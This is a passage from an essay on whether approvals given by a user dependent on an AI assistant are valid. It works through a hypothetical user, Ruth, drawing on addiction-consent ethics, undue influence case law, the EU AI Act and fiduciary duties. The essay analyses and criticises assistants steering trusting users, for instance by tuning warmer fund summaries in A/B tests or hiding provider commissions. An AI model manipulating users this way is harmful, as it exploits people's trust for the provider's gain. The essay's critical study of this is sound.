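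The analogy has limits. Trial rules restrict how far doctors can adapt treatment to one patient, whereas an assistant may adapt its advice to Ruth, so she could be right that it does. A patient can also have the misconception without depending on anyone, and a clear explanation might correct it. The debate therefore supports the claim that consent can fail when nobody has misled the person, but it doesn't show that dependence causes the failure.

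Explanation may work less well when people respond to a machine as a companion. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that users of social robots may be unable to make a meaningful decision, however well informed they are, because lifelike behaviour triggers social instincts. But they report that robots in the room provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so their argument applies less clearly to Ruth's assistant.

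### Consenting to a heroin prescription

Several countries have run trials that give medical heroin to people whose heroin addiction has not responded to other treatments. The researchers need consent from people who are addicted to the drug being offered.

The philosopher Louis Charland argued in 2002 that researchers should presume that people addicted to a drug cannot consent to an offer of it, unless shown otherwise. *A Puzzling Anomaly* (Charland, 2020) restates two reasons for this view. First, if addiction is by definition compulsive, there is reason to doubt that an addicted person can properly decide about such an offer. Second, severely addicted people often lack the stable values needed to weigh risks against benefits. *Problems of Control* compares this reasoning with English court decisions about patients who refuse treatment for anorexia. Charland now accepts that his call for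 this presumption may have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole", and limits his doubts to severe cases.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend the opposite view in *Addiction and autonomy* (2006). They argue that only an irresistible outside force makes a choice non-autonomous, and that heroin exerts no such force. The desire for heroin is a strong appetite, comparable to hunger or sexual desire, and many people quit without help. Heroin users are likely to be sober when they approach researchers, so they can think clearly about the offer. In Foddy and Savulescu's view, anyone who wants to stop them should argue from harm or paternalism rather than claim that they lack free will.

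Evidence on whether addiction impairs the capacity to consent is limited. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016) compared 53 people who had substance use disorders with 50 people who had no psychiatric diagnosis, and found no significant difference in capacity to consent to research. Charland replies that the study did not report how severe the disorders were, so it provides little evidence about the people in heroin trials. Henden disagrees with Charland, noting that only a third of the people offered a place in a Swiss trial took it, which suggests that many can say no.

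Henden thinks both sides are wrong to focus on whether the desire is resistible. Someone who could not resist heroin could still buy it on the street, so she might join the trial because she preferred it to doing that. Another person might be able to resist heroin but join because life on the street had become unbearable and she did not believe she could quit. This may have happened in the Geneva trial, where 22 of the 27 people in the experimental group suffered from severe depression and 18 had attempted suicide. Henden would therefore not presume that such people can consent. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* (Henden and Bærøe, 2015) recommends judging each case separately.

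Others ask which decisions addiction affects. Levy (2015), in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent*, argues that addiction makes people choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances, and that these don't arise in research and treatment programmes. Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, says that addiction damages the ability to choose between using a drug and not using it, but not between two sources of it, so a person can validly choose prescribed heroin over street heroin. Krieger adds that addicted people give too much weight to a dose they can have immediately, so clinics should take care over timing and ask for consent when the person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal.

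Little of the argument about compulsion applies to Ruth. She has no craving for the assistant and no withdrawal symptoms, and it offered her a fund rather than more of its own help. A closer parallel would be an offer of more assistance, such as a standing permission to manage all her savings. Henden's point about alternatives does apply, because a user can wrongly believe that she could not manage alone. Krieger's question about which choices are affected also applies, but the answer is less reassuring. Participants in a heroin trial do not rely on heroin for information about the trial, whereas Ruth's assistant found the fund, described it and presented the button. Her dependence could therefore affect her choice about anything she knows only through the assistant.

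### Does the argument prove too much?

Martin Schechter, who led the NAOMI heroin trials in Canada, called the idea that addicted people cannot consent "paternalistic and demeaning". He told The Tyee (2012) that, by the same reasoning, someone dying of cancer and desperate for a cure could not consent either, and cancer research would have to stop. People also depend on doctors, spouses and glasses, and few people think this invalidates what they agree to. Xu and colleagues themselves hold that all human beings are vulnerable and dependent on others. If so, dependence can't be what separates valid approvals from invalid ones.

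Glasses are the easy case because they don't recommend purchases and the wearer notices when they stop working. A patient who depends on a doctor can often ask another doctor. A woman whose husband has always handled the money is much more like Ruth, and a defender of the view could say that her approval doesn't authorize whatever he puts in front of her either. That position is close to the theory that undue influence law protects people whose consent is impaired.

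Henden's account of voluntariness has more trouble with Schechter's objection. A patient with gangrene who agrees to lose a leg because she would otherwise die has no acceptable alternative, yet surely the surgeon may operate. Henden treats a choice as voluntary if the person makes it because she likes the option so much, but hardly any patient would choose amputation for that reason. One could reply that the surgeon did not cause the gangrene and cannot cure it without amputating, whereas a provider could let Ruth refuse the data request without losing her bill payments. This reply is plausible, but it makes the validity of her approval depend partly on what the provider could have done, which a view about dependence alone was supposed to avoid.

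Defenders can also narrow the claim by saying that dependence matters only beyond some threshold, much as Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than complete understanding. A single score would not set that threshold well. Charland explains that the most widely used test of capacity to consent to treatment has no total score, because a patient may do well on most abilities and still have a critical deficit in one. Ruth might understand perfectly what a fund is but have no way to find out what this one charges. It would be better to assess separately whether she could have discovered a serious flaw and whether she could have refused, and to demand more as the stakes rise. Any such threshold will treat some very similar people differently, but an age of consent does too.

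Another reply is that dependence invalidates approval only in the area where the person is dependent. Ruth's approval of a fund could then be invalid while her approval of a holiday remains valid. Buijsman and colleagues stress that some losses of autonomy are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better code with an AI. The reply also partly answers the worry that the view would stop disabled people from making contracts. A blind man who needs an assistant to read energy tariffs aloud may still be an excellent judge of tariffs. But he relies on it to read them correctly, so the limit protects him only if that reliance stays below the threshold. The limit also restricts the view less as an assistant covers more areas of life.

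Approvals that deepen dependence may deserve special concern. Xu and colleagues adopt the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for vulnerability that a helpful measure creates or makes worse. If Ruth approves a bad purchase, she may find out and do better next time. If she lets the assistant take over the last account she still reads herself, she is less likely to notice later mistakes, or to notice if handing over the account was a mistake. But deepening dependence can't by itself invalidate an approval. A patient who accepts a pacemaker will need cardiologists for the rest of her life, and her consent is still valid. Deepening dependence can justify asking for clearer understanding before the approval counts.

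With these replies, the view avoids absurd conclusions but applies to fewer cases. In most of the remaining cases, the approval is invalid because the person did not understand enough or did not think she could refuse. Dependence explains how she came to be in that position, but a person could end up in it without being dependent.

### Users who are glad to depend

Ruth enjoys her evening conversations and does not miss the gas bill. If she is happy to depend on the assistant, it may seem patronising to say that her dependence undermines her autonomy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a "willing addict" who is delighted with the addiction and would restore it if it weakened. Many philosophers regard such a person as fully autonomous.

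Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, disagrees. People who use drugs to manage their emotions may come to build their idea of a good life around what the drug does for them. They then take the drug willingly, but the addiction has shaped the values that lead them to endorse it. Ruth's contentment could have a similar origin, although plenty of people are content to let someone else handle their bills for ordinary reasons.

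The philosopher John Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if she would disavow it on learning how she acquired it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she had suppressed from memory. If she would reject her devotion on learning this, it was not autonomous. Someone who thinks her upbringing was too strict may still accept the person she became because of it.

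An earlier version of the test leads to a different conclusion about Ruth. Under the 1991 conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, what matters is whether the person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted it had she paid attention. Suppose that two years ago Ruth would have been horrified to hear that she would one day leave all her money matters to an assistant, but that now, knowing exactly how it happened, she doesn't mind. Her willingness to do this fails the earlier test but passes the later one. The later version seems better, since people often come to value changes they would once have resisted. It is also more lenient towards gradual dependence, because the process that removes a skill may also remove the wish to have it back.

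Christman guards against this by requiring that nothing distort the person's reflection so badly that it guarantees the result. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) warns that manipulation can produce a whole life of consistent desires, so the consistency of Ruth's values proves little. If she reflected on her dependence only by discussing it with the assistant, that reflection might not count. But a friendly assistant is much milder than Christman's examples, which include torture and drugs that prevent concentration. Later regret would not settle whether her approval was valid either. In a passage quoted in *Pleasure and Addiction*, Foddy and Savulescu point out that people make choices they regret, sometimes repeatedly.

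Christman's test therefore answers the objection without invalidating the approval of everyone who is happy to depend on an assistant. Ruth's endorsement counts if she would still give it after hearing an honest account of how it arose. In practice, a provider that sees only her click cannot tell whether she would.

### How Ruth's approvals fare

Her routine approvals of bills mostly remain valid. The sums are small, and she might well be content to have left the bills to the assistant even after thinking about how that happened.

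It is doubtful that Ruth's approval of the transfer was valid. She could have refused freely, so the doubt is about whether she was able to judge it. If the summary left out the exit charge, her approval is invalid both on this view and on the view that a competent adult's approval stands. The two views disagree when the summary was accurate and complete. Ruth then had the facts she needed, and the case against her approval is that she would have clicked just as readily if the assistant had got them wrong. If that is true, she was going along with the assistant and had not authorized the transfer. If a missing charge or an odd-sounding fund would have made her stop and ring the bank, her approval is valid despite two years of dependence.

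Her approval of the data request is harder to defend. She had little idea what she was permitting, and the permission could make her more dependent by helping the provider learn how to persuade her. If she agreed because she thought the assistant would otherwise stop paying her bills, her approval was also involuntary on Henden's account.

An approval can be invalid even if the provider is not to blame. If the provider acted in good faith, the natural remedy is to undo the transfer without punishing anyone. But if the fund has fallen by a third in the meantime, somebody must bear a £10,000 loss, and Ruth's state of mind when she clicked does not determine who.

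## The case that approval fails when dependence is exploited

English courts can use the law of undue influence to decide whether Ruth or somebody else should bear that £10,000 loss. They examine how the other side obtained her agreement, and if it did so by abusing her trust, she can have the transaction set aside. On this approach, an approval fails if the stronger party exploited the other's dependence to get it, but dependence alone does not invalidate it.

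Undue influence belongs to equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to supplement the common law. The common law released people from agreements they made under duress, which originally meant blatant coercion such as violence. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a House of Lords decision that is now the leading English case, Lord Nicholls explained that equity also covered other unacceptable ways of getting someone to agree. The case combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts.

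### How a court decides

Undue influence can be overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. It can also arise from a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. This may happen without any persuasion, because someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may go along with whatever that person proposes. Lawyers usually call these two forms "actual" and "presumed" undue influence. Lord Clyde, another of the judges, disliked the labels because they mix up what undue influence is with how people prove it.

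Nobody threatened Ruth, so she would have to base her case on the relationship, by proving that she placed trust and confidence in the other party or that it had gained ascendancy over her in some other way. For a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court presumes influence and will not hear evidence against it. Those relationships don't include husband and wife or a user and an assistant, and a bank does not normally have this kind of influence over its customers. But Ruth's two years of using the assistant for bills and health questions would be good evidence of trust.

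She would also have to show that the transaction calls for an explanation, meaning that ordinary motives do not readily account for it. Lord Nicholls thought that without this requirement the law would be open to ridicule, because courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent and every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fees. A transaction that is worse for the weaker party needs a better explanation. Strictly, she need not have lost anything, but people seldom go to court over a transaction that did them no harm.

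If she proves both, the evidential burden shifts, and the other side must produce evidence that she acted freely. If it can't, the court will infer that the other side abused its influence.

When someone makes a large gift to a person they depend on, showing that they knew what they were doing is not enough to make the gift valid. In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a retired teacher named Dennis Pritler relied on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, for shopping and meals. He had authorised her to draw on his bank account, which she did mainly to pay his bills. On the day he went into hospital in September 1999, he told her to cash in all his investments and keep the money. The investments came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing them in exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000. The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that he made it freely. The Court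 of Appeal still set it aside, because nobody had told him how much he was giving away or what it would leave him to live on, so he had not given it "full, free and informed thought".

Osborn's lawyer argued that she had done nothing sinister. The judges doubted that, since she had lied to the solicitors handling the estate, but they added that even blameless conduct would not have been a defence.

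Allen (2022) recounts the history of *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 case. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave money and railway stock inherited from her father to its mother superior. Members could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent. The court found that nobody had pressed Miss Allcard to give and that the superior had not used the gifts for personal gain, but it still held that the superior had failed to show that the gifts were free of influence.

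The trial judge gave weight to how freely Miss Allcard chose to join the sisterhood, after advice from her brother, a barrister. The appeal judges looked instead at her position when she made the gifts. The same distinction applies to the argument that Ruth authorized the transfer two years ago, when she decided to let the assistant run her finances. Even if she made that decision freely, it does not show that she was still independent on the evening she clicked.

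Miss Allcard nevertheless lost. She left the sisterhood in 1879 but did not ask for her money back until 1885. The CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence* quotes Lord Justice Lindley, who was not convinced she had been unaware that the sisterhood's right to the money was questionable. Her gifts were voidable, so they remained valid unless she challenged them in time, which she did not do.

Delay counts against a person only once she is free of the influence. In *Evans v Lloyd* (2013), which Law Journals summarises, the court found no undue influence but said that a failure to object while such a relationship lasted would not have barred the claim. So Ruth would not lose her claim by staying silent while the assistant runs her affairs, but she would have to act promptly after she stopped relying on it. A deadline is fair to the other side because without one she could wait for years, then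 keep the fund if it had risen or cancel if it had fallen.

### California's factors, and another meaning of the term

California's elder abuse law, which protects people aged 65 and over, includes a version of the undue influence doctrine. Section 15610.70 of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider how vulnerable the person was, what authority the influencer appeared to have, what tactics the influencer used and how fair the result was, though an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. Dependency and isolation are evidence of vulnerability, and courts consider whether the influencer knew or should have known of them. The tactics include controlling the person's access to information, using affection, and initiating changes to the person's property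 in haste or in secret.

If Ruth lived in California, several of these factors would favour her. She depended on the assistant and enjoyed its company, it was her only source of information about the fund, and it proposed the transfer. But she could have ignored the button for a week, and if the fund was sound and fairly priced, the outcome would not be inequitable.

Research ethicists use "undue influence" in a different sense. In the Belmont Report (1979), which shaped American rules on research with human subjects, it means offering an excessive or improper reward to get someone to agree. A £5,000 payment for joining a risky drug trial might count, even if the volunteer had never met the researchers and did not trust them. The mother superior offered Miss Allcard no such reward. Ruth's case would raise this concern if the provider offered her a large discount for her conversation history.

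### Impaired consent or exploitation

Lawyers disagree about why a court should undo these transactions. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1995) that the reason is that the weaker party's consent is impaired. In their view, her dependence is so excessive that her capacity to judge for herself falls well below normal, and she deserves relief whether or not anyone behaved badly.

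Rick Bigwood's *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand* (2011) locates the problem in the stronger party's conduct. Bigwood starts from people's freedom to make foolish bargains, which judges should not second-guess. Undue influence, like duress, lets a person challenge a transaction that was really the product of "victimisation", an unconscientious use of power over her. Exploitation in the strict sense is deliberate, in that the stronger party knows about the other's special weakness, or recklessly disregards it, and uses it for their own ends.

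The two theories differ when the provider acts in good faith. Suppose Ruth would approve any fund the assistant named, and the provider neither knows this nor gains from it. Her consent may be impaired even though nobody has exploited her.

Judges have supported both sides. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused influence. But the judges in *Hammond* said they would have set the gift aside even if Osborn's conduct had been faultless. In a 2022 case about a mortgaged estate in Tobago, the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, agreed with Birks and Chin that undue influence need not be a civil wrong. Mills (2023), in *Undue Reticence on Undue Influence?*, thinks it unclear whether the Privy Council accepted the rest of Birks and Chin's theory. The Privy Council also approved a passage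 that calls the weaker party a "victim", which suggests that bad conduct still matters.

If Birks and Chin are right, this view comes close to saying that dependence itself invalidates approval. The difference would be that this view also requires the transaction to call for an explanation. If only deliberate exploitation counts, a provider could protect itself by never asking which of its users are dependent.

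Bigwood's idea of "transactional neglect" falls between these positions. It comes from a neighbouring doctrine, unconscionable dealing, under which courts in Australia and New Zealand help people who made a deal while under a serious disadvantage. The courts sometimes do this when the stronger party did not know about the disadvantage but should have. For Bigwood, a party is neglectful if it has reason to suspect that the other is specially vulnerable and does not take reasonable precautions before accepting the benefit.

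This standard suits assistants better than either of the others. A provider can't know what Ruth is thinking, but it may be able to see from its logs that she has clicked "allow" hundreds of times and never opened a document. It is reasonable to expect a provider with those records to take more care over a £30,000 request than over a gas bill.

### A stricter test from bioethics

*Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (2009), by Paul Appelbaum, Charles Lidz and Robert Klitzman, argues that a decision is involuntary only if an influence on it was external, intentional and illegitimate, and caused the person to decide as she did. By this test, a patient who joins a trial because she is desperately ill still decides voluntarily, since nobody used her illness to make her join. The test therefore solves the amputation problem that Henden's account faced.

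Whether Ruth's transfer passes this test depends on facts she cannot see. The influence was external because it came from the assistant. It was intentional if people at the provider set out to steer users toward that fund. A hidden commission would make it illegitimate. It caused her decision if, without it, she would have left her savings alone or chosen another fund.

The test is harder for Ruth to meet than the test for undue influence. Miss Allcard would probably fail it because nobody set out to make her give. She would also have to prove every element herself, whereas a court applying undue influence shifts the burden of proof to whoever gained. The tests differ partly because they have different purposes. Appelbaum and colleagues wanted to know when consent to research is involuntary, while a court also has to decide who keeps the money when nobody can prove what happened. A provider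 holds nearly all the evidence about how its assistant chose the fund, so there is a good case for making the provider explain the choice.

### Who influenced Ruth?

The assistant does not want Ruth's money or anything else. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) note that AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define, while courts have generally applied undue influence to dealings between humans. They still see a concern for private law, because these services combine apparent expertise with personal data about the people they advise. The leading cases involve a mother superior, a neighbour and several husbands, so applying them to an assistant means arguing by analogy. In 2026 scholars were still asking whether and how the doctrine could respond.

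The assistant is most naturally seen as the means by which the provider influences Ruth. If a bank trained its sales staff to befriend lonely customers and profited from their influence, it could not avoid responsibility by saying that the influence was the staff's. A provider is in a similar position because it decides which products its assistant may recommend, how warmly it talks and what its developers reward it for.

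The assistant's lack of motives is less of an obstacle than it seems. Judges have asked "how the intention was produced" since 1807, and they can answer by tracing how Ruth came to want the fund. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a similar approach to AI law in general. Marks reports in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that they would treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards rather than by mental state.

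It is harder to say whom Ruth trusts. She might not be able to name the company behind the assistant, so it sounds odd to say she placed confidence in it. But the doctrine, as Lord Nicholls described it, also covers dependence on one side and ascendancy or control on the other, and a company can have control over someone who has never heard of it.

Several companies may also share the work. One might train the underlying model, another sell the assistant and a third supply the list of funds, and each could blame the others. A court should look for the company that both controlled what Ruth saw and gained from what she did. If no company did both, the analogy with the mother superior fails, and it would be hard to call what happened exploitation.

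### Whether the provider's gain is enough

A provider that charges Ruth £10 a month profits from her dependence, in the sense that she would cancel if she could manage alone. That can't be enough to undo her approvals. Like the doctor's reasonable fees in Lord Nicholls's example, her subscription is an ordinary payment for a useful service and needs no explanation.

A commission on the fund is different because it gives the provider a reason to recommend one fund over another. Suppose two funds hold the same shares and grow by 5% a year before charges. One charges 0.2% a year, while the other charges 1.5% and passes most of that to the provider. After ten years, Ruth's £30,000 would be worth about £47,900 in the cheap fund and £42,300 in the expensive one. Ordinary motives easily explain moving savings out of a poor account, but not giving up £5,600 to hold the same shares. In a close human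 parallel from Lord Nicholls, a husband whose wife relies on him to manage their finances abuses his influence if he puts his own interests before hers and chooses for both of them on that basis.

Keeping none of the money would not help the provider's case either. The mother superior had used Miss Allcard's gifts for religious and charitable purposes, but Lord Justice Bowen said that someone with dominant religious influence may not benefit from it even "indirectly" unless the giver had a full opportunity to get outside advice. Bowen described this rule as a fetter on the recipient's conscience, not a limit on the giver's freedom to dispose of her property. That distinction helps answer the objection that protecting dependent people takes away their power to make contracts.

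In *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, Tjong Tjin Tai observes that contract law allows marketing to influence people as long as it doesn't become an abusive commercial practice, and that scholars have said little about where the boundary lies. The law of undue influence suggests one possible boundary, where people trust the party influencing them to look after their interests. Customers know that a supermarket puts chocolate beside the till to sell it, but Ruth's assistant presents itself as managing her affairs, so she has no reason to be on her guard.

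Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, would therefore ban undisclosed promotion in companion-like conversations, arguing that it erases the boundary between a market transaction and intimate communication. Disclosure would help Ruth. If she read "we earn £300 if you choose this fund", she would know that the assistant was also selling. But that might not be enough if she trusts the assistant so much that she would choose the fund anyway. An equity textbook quoted in *Hammond* states that "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

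### When a third party receives the money

Pritler's money went to the neighbour he depended on, but Ruth's £30,000 goes to a fund company she has no relationship with, which may have done nothing wrong. Traditionally, a court would release someone in Ruth's position from a bargain only if the other party had known about the undue influence.

The House of Lords made an exception for lenders. When a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure she understands the risks, usually by relying on a solicitor's confirmation. If it doesn't, the law treats the bank as knowing about any undue influence. Judges had already applied the rule to a junior employee who offered her flat as security for her employer's overdraft, and Lord Nicholls extended it to every guarantor whose relationship with the debtor is not commercial. He wanted a simple trigger because banks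 cannot investigate how much a particular wife trusts her husband. The protection is modest, and *Box ticking justice* (2025) criticises it as box-ticking in practice.

This rule does not cover Ruth's purchase, because she bought an investment for herself and did not guarantee anyone's debts. But its reasoning could be extended to a fund company that pays providers for customers. Such a company knows that its orders come from people relying on an adviser with a stake in the sale. It can see the risk without investigating how Ruth feels about her assistant, and a rule that applied to every commission-paying fund would be as simple as the one for banks.

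The Privy Council's decision in the Tobago case supports the opposite conclusion. A lawyer who stood to gain only the usual fees had prepared a mortgage in favour of a bank. The judges said that when a third party benefits, an ordinary commercial transaction by someone in business should rarely call for an explanation just because it turns out badly. Ruth is not in business, and a commission is more than a usual fee. But if her provider earns only its subscription, she resembles that lawyer's client, and the fund company could probably keep her money.

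If she could set the purchase aside against the fund company, she would return her units and get her £30,000 back, and the company would bear the loss. Otherwise, she would have to pursue the provider. Its commission might be a few hundred pounds, so making the provider give that up would not cover her loss. She would need another ground for compensation, such as a breach of the duties advisers owe their clients.

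### Dependence that nobody planned

A provider might object that it can hardly have exploited a dependence it never meant to create. It built a reliable way to pay bills, people came to need it, and later it added a feature that recommends funds.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because exploiting a weakness doesn't require causing it. Bigwood mentions an American case in which whalers stranded in the Arctic agreed to exorbitant terms to be rescued. The rescuers had not wrecked the ship, but they took advantage of men who had no other way home. Similarly, a provider that discovers its users will approve almost anything, and then sells them expensive funds, exploits them even if their dependence arose by accident.

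Some companies may not be able to make the objection. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) identified 276 dark patterns (interface designs that steer or trick users) in five popular companion apps. The researchers think the companies probably intended them to increase engagement, personal disclosure and sales. The study covers only companion apps, so it does not show how providers of bill-paying assistants behave.

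The difficult case is one in which nobody notices that dependence is being exploited. For example, a provider might test two summaries of the same fund, showing each to 1,000 people. In both groups, half the people open the fund's documents, and 10% of those who do buy the fund. Among people who don't open the documents, 20% buy after reading a plain summary and 40% buy after reading a warmer one. The provider adopts the warmer summary because it raises sales from 150 to 250, but all 100 extra buyers are people who didn't open the documents.

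No one at the company intended to take advantage of people who trust the assistant too much, and perhaps no one looked at the breakdown. The influence is therefore hard to call intentional under Appelbaum and colleagues' test. The provider is still at fault under Bigwood's standard of neglect, because it could easily have looked and had good reason to. If it sees the breakdown and keeps the warmer summary anyway, it is exploiting these users in the strict sense.

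In some remaining cases, the provider took every reasonable precaution and still gained. The objection then succeeds against any theory that requires fault. A court following *Hammond* might still set aside a transaction that called for an explanation if nobody could give one. This would only return both sides to where they started, without punishing the provider, though it may seem harsh.

### The European ban on manipulation

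The European Union has made some exploitation of this kind illegal. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. It also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems designed to materially distort behaviour and systems that have that effect.

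Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Losing £5,600 over ten years might be significant for Ruth, but it would be much harder to prove that personalised offers had harmed her. A system that costs each of a million users £20 could also fall outside the bans, even if it earns its provider a lot of money. English courts, by contrast, do not require proof of loss to find undue influence.

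The Act also does not list dependence on an assistant as a vulnerability. Ruth, who is 68, might qualify because of her age, but a regulator would have to show that the system exploited her age and not merely her two years of habit. A man of 30 who relied on the assistant as heavily would have to fit another category or prove manipulation. A breach exposes the provider to fines but does not cancel what the user agreed to.

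The Act does not govern an assistant that operates only in Britain. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, tested British law against four imagined assistants that caused harms including financial loss, and found significant gaps in every scenario.

### What Ruth could undo

On this view, Ruth's approval is valid if the provider earned nothing from the transfer and the fund was a reasonable choice. She relied on the assistant and did not check, but nobody took advantage of that. Those who think dependence alone can invalidate an approval would still ask whether she could have noticed a serious mistake.

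If the assistant steered her into an expensive fund without telling her that the fund paid the provider a commission, she has a strong case that it abused her trust. She should then be able to void the transfer, though whether she could recover the money from the fund company would depend on what that company knew or should have known. If the four lines did mention the commission, her case is weaker but not hopeless, since she could have understood the conflict of interest and still deferred to the assistant.

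The data request fits the old cases more closely in one respect, because the provider both influenced her and received the benefit. She was used to saying yes to it, and by asking her it obtained two years of her private questions for its own marketing. A permission that broad seems to call for an explanation. But the cases concern money and property, and a judge might regard one person's data as too minor, like a Christmas present. Setting the approval aside would also help her less than getting her savings back would, because the provider might already have used the questions.

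## The case for protecting users by means other than approval

Letting Ruth withdraw her approval achieves little once the provider has used her questions to decide what to sell her. Some writers conclude that the law should rely less on approval. They would protect users with duties on the provider and limits on what its assistant may do that apply whether or not the user has approved.

Shoppers already have this kind of protection. Solove (2024) points out in *Murky Consent* that people can agree to buy unhealthy food but not tainted food. Because of that rule, no court has to ask whether a customer read the label or trusted the grocer too much. Rules for providers could likewise protect Ruth without anyone having to work out what she was thinking that evening.

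### Murky consent

Solove writes only about consent to the use of personal data, and thinks most of it is a fiction. His article cites an estimate that a person would need about 201 hours a year, or five working weeks, to read privacy notices. Shorter notices leave out too much to be informative. Asking people for consent more often makes them click just to dismiss the question, so consent becomes less reliable as the law relies on it more.

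The usual remedy is to ask for an explicit click instead of treating silence as agreement. Solove thinks this can make matters worse, because a company with a record of people clicking "allow" may feel entitled to do more with their data. Ruth's second approval gave the provider such a record.

Solove would still keep consent. Some people are happy to trade their data for a discount, and if every poorly informed choice were void, the government would have to decide almost every use of data. "Murky consent" is a middle category between consent and its absence. It gives a company a narrow permission that the person can revoke and that regulators or courts can find invalid. To keep that permission, the company must meet four duties. It must ask in a way that suits the risk, with a simple notice for trivial uses and warnings or enforced pauses for dangerous ones. It must not use data in ways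 people wouldn't reasonably expect, so it couldn't start training AI on users' messages just by adding a line to a notice. It must put users' interests before its own, and it must not expose users or society to unreasonable risk.

Even if those duties provide all of Ruth's protection, the click still has a purpose because it lets her say no. Refusing leaves her where she was, so she needs to understand much less to refuse than to permit. A provider could therefore accept every refusal as final while treating any approval as provisional.

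Solove's approach creates uncertainty, because it would make companies uneasy whenever they rely on murky consent and have regulators decide case by case what is reasonable. That uncertainty is tolerable for data, since a company in doubt can choose not to use Ruth's history. It would be bad for payments, because a fund company that has invested her £30,000 needs to know whether the purchase stands. For the transfer, it makes more sense to put duties on the provider than to invent a weaker kind of approval.

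### What loyalty requires before the question

Loyalty is the most demanding of these duties. It comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who must act in the interests of those who rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) argued that many online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". Like a lawyer's clients, their users can't monitor what happens to the information they hand over, yet the companies encourage users to trust them. Balkin accepted that a company's duties might be narrower than a lawyer's.

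Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that fiduciary duties were an adequate response to companies whose business depends on surveillance. They feared that such duties would make people complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Solove replied on the TeachPrivacy blog that they had taken the idea too literally, since lawmakers could adapt concepts from fiduciary law without applying it directly. Their concern still applies to a provider that earns its income from commissions. If the provider has a legal duty of loyalty but can still earn those commissions, it has a reason to break the law every time it recommends something.

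Marks has a different explanation for why the proposal never took hold in law. Fiduciary duties arise where someone delegates a defined task to another party and becomes vulnerable by trusting them, and digital platforms did not fit that pattern. AI systems that companies market as advisers or agents fit it much better. On this account, whether a provider owes such duties depends on how it markets and designs the assistant, how the assistant presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. The company that offers the assistant to users would owe the duties, but only within the task the assistant took on, and it could not disclaim them in its terms of service.

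A company that decides what people see can profit at their expense without overriding their choices. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog are concerned with this kind of self-dealing by companies that control so much of "what we see and click". Loyalty would therefore matter most before the assistant asked for Ruth's approval. The assistant would have to rank funds by what they offered her, so a cheap fund would come ahead of an expensive one that held the same shares. It would have to consider whether Ruth, at 68, might need the money soon, and treat leaving it in savings as a real option. It could not use her history or her fondness for it to find the words most likely to persuade her. If the case for moving the money was weak, it should not ask her to do so. Marks's duty of care would also require the assistant to be competent at what the provider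 built it to do. An assistant that is good at handling bills but poor at choosing funds should refer her to someone better.

Human fiduciaries can usually keep a benefit if the client gives fully informed consent. If a provider could do the same, Ruth's protection would again depend on her click. Marks rules out disclaimers in standard terms, but a prompt reading "we earn £300 if you choose this fund" is not a standard term. Banning commissions that vary with the recommendation would be safer for users who depend heavily on an assistant. The provider could still charge a flat fee whichever fund Ruth chose. Some users would pay more as a result, because commissions can subsidise a cheap or free service.

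Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, add that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI instead of a person. If a human adviser would owe Ruth the highest standard of care, so would a company that gave the same job to software. They also argue that a warning does not excuse careless design. The same should be true of an "allow" button, which does little more than warn.

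Another of their principles counts against Ruth. Someone who uses an AI agent to make a contract can't object later that they didn't know what it was doing. If the assistant bought the fund as Ruth's agent, she would probably be bound to the fund company, and her complaint would be against the assistant's provider.

### What American states require

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws on companion chatbots that twelve American states had passed by September 2026. Three were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the person to crisis services. Several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's law also covers other professionals, including dietitians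 and attorneys.

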